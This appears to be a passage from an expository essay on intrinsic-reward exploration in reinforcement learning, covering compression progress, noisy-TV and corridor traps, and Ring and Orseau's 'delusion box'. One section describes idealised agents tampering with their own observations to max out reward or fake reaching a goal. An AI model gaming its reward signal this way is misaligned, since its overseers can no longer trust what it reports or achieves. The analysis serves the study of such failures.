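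Compression progress can fail to distinguish useful evidence from useless evidence. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, one of a machine's two buttons reveals a hidden bit that distinguishes the possible worlds, while the other flips a coin. The machine then repeats its first answer forever. On average over the possible worlds, the two buttons' answers have the same statistics. Therefore, for any fixed compressor that doesn't know which button is which, under at least one wiring of the buttons, a policy with the highest possible reward presses the coin-flip button.

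### Learnable but not worth learning

An agent that can influence what it observes could try to manufacture its own discoveries. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. They consider four idealised agents. A reward-seeking agent sets its reward to the maximum, a goal-seeking agent makes its observations show that the goal has been reached, and a prediction-seeking agent makes its observations easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It already knows what it told the box to output, so it can't learn anything about the rest of the environment from the output. Orseau told MIRI in 2013 that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked" by manipulating the environment.

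Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker applies to an agent that has unlimited computing power and already knows its true environment. A limited agent can't foresee everything its own programs will output. If it is rewarded for prediction error, it could make the box run a pseudorandom generator and then watch its output forever.

A limited agent can learn from some of the observations it generates itself. Finzi and colleagues point to Conway's Game of Life, where one simple rule on a grid produces moving shapes whose behaviour an observer can study. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games using only the rules and games against itself. The knowledge-seeker's immunity to the box therefore doesn't extend to a limited agent, and we can't assume that every use of the box is a delusion. What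 the agent learns there may still not be worth knowing.

The same doubt arises without a box, in an endless corridor of rooms like room A, each with its own fixed number unrelated to the others. Under the earlier assumptions for room A, each new room yields a total of about 5.33 in prediction error, 4 in learning progress, 1.33 in ensemble disagreement and 5.33 in RND error. Subtracting the noise floor changes nothing, because the floor is zero. If each number is equally likely to be any of eight, an exact Bayesian agent gains 3 bits per room. Each reward fades within a room but starts again in the next, so any of the five remedies could keep an agent moving down the corridor forever, learning useless numbers.

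For an exact Bayesian agent, a steady supply of new coins with unknown odds is a worse trap than the noisy TV. With a uniform prior over each coin's probability of heads, a hundred flips of one coin give the agent about 2.7 bits of information about that probability, but one flip of each of a hundred coins gives it 27.9 bits in total.

Trivia would also change the agent's choice in the alarm environment. If the display had 200 pixels with unknown odds, its first frame would provide 56 bits, compared with 1 bit for inspecting, so an agent seeking information would play. This would not be a mistake by Viteri and colleagues' standard, because each choice would provide evidence that the other can't reproduce. The standard ranks policies by the information they reveal, without giving extra weight to important facts.

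Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, giving zero weight to a pseudorandom sequence and more to books or human faces. This would work, but someone has to supply the weights, and an intrinsic reward is meant to remove the need for such guidance. Finzi and colleagues' measure of structure also does not account for relevance to any particular task. But they find that it correlates with how well models handle unfamiliar data, so the amount of structure may be a rough guide to its usefulness.

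Extrinsic reward can distinguish the corridor from the route to the goal, but only after the agent has earned some. With β = 0.01, the value that Burda and colleagues used in Atari, a room that yields 5.33 in prediction error adds only about 0.05 to the total reward, so one point from the task is worth about as much as 19 such rooms.
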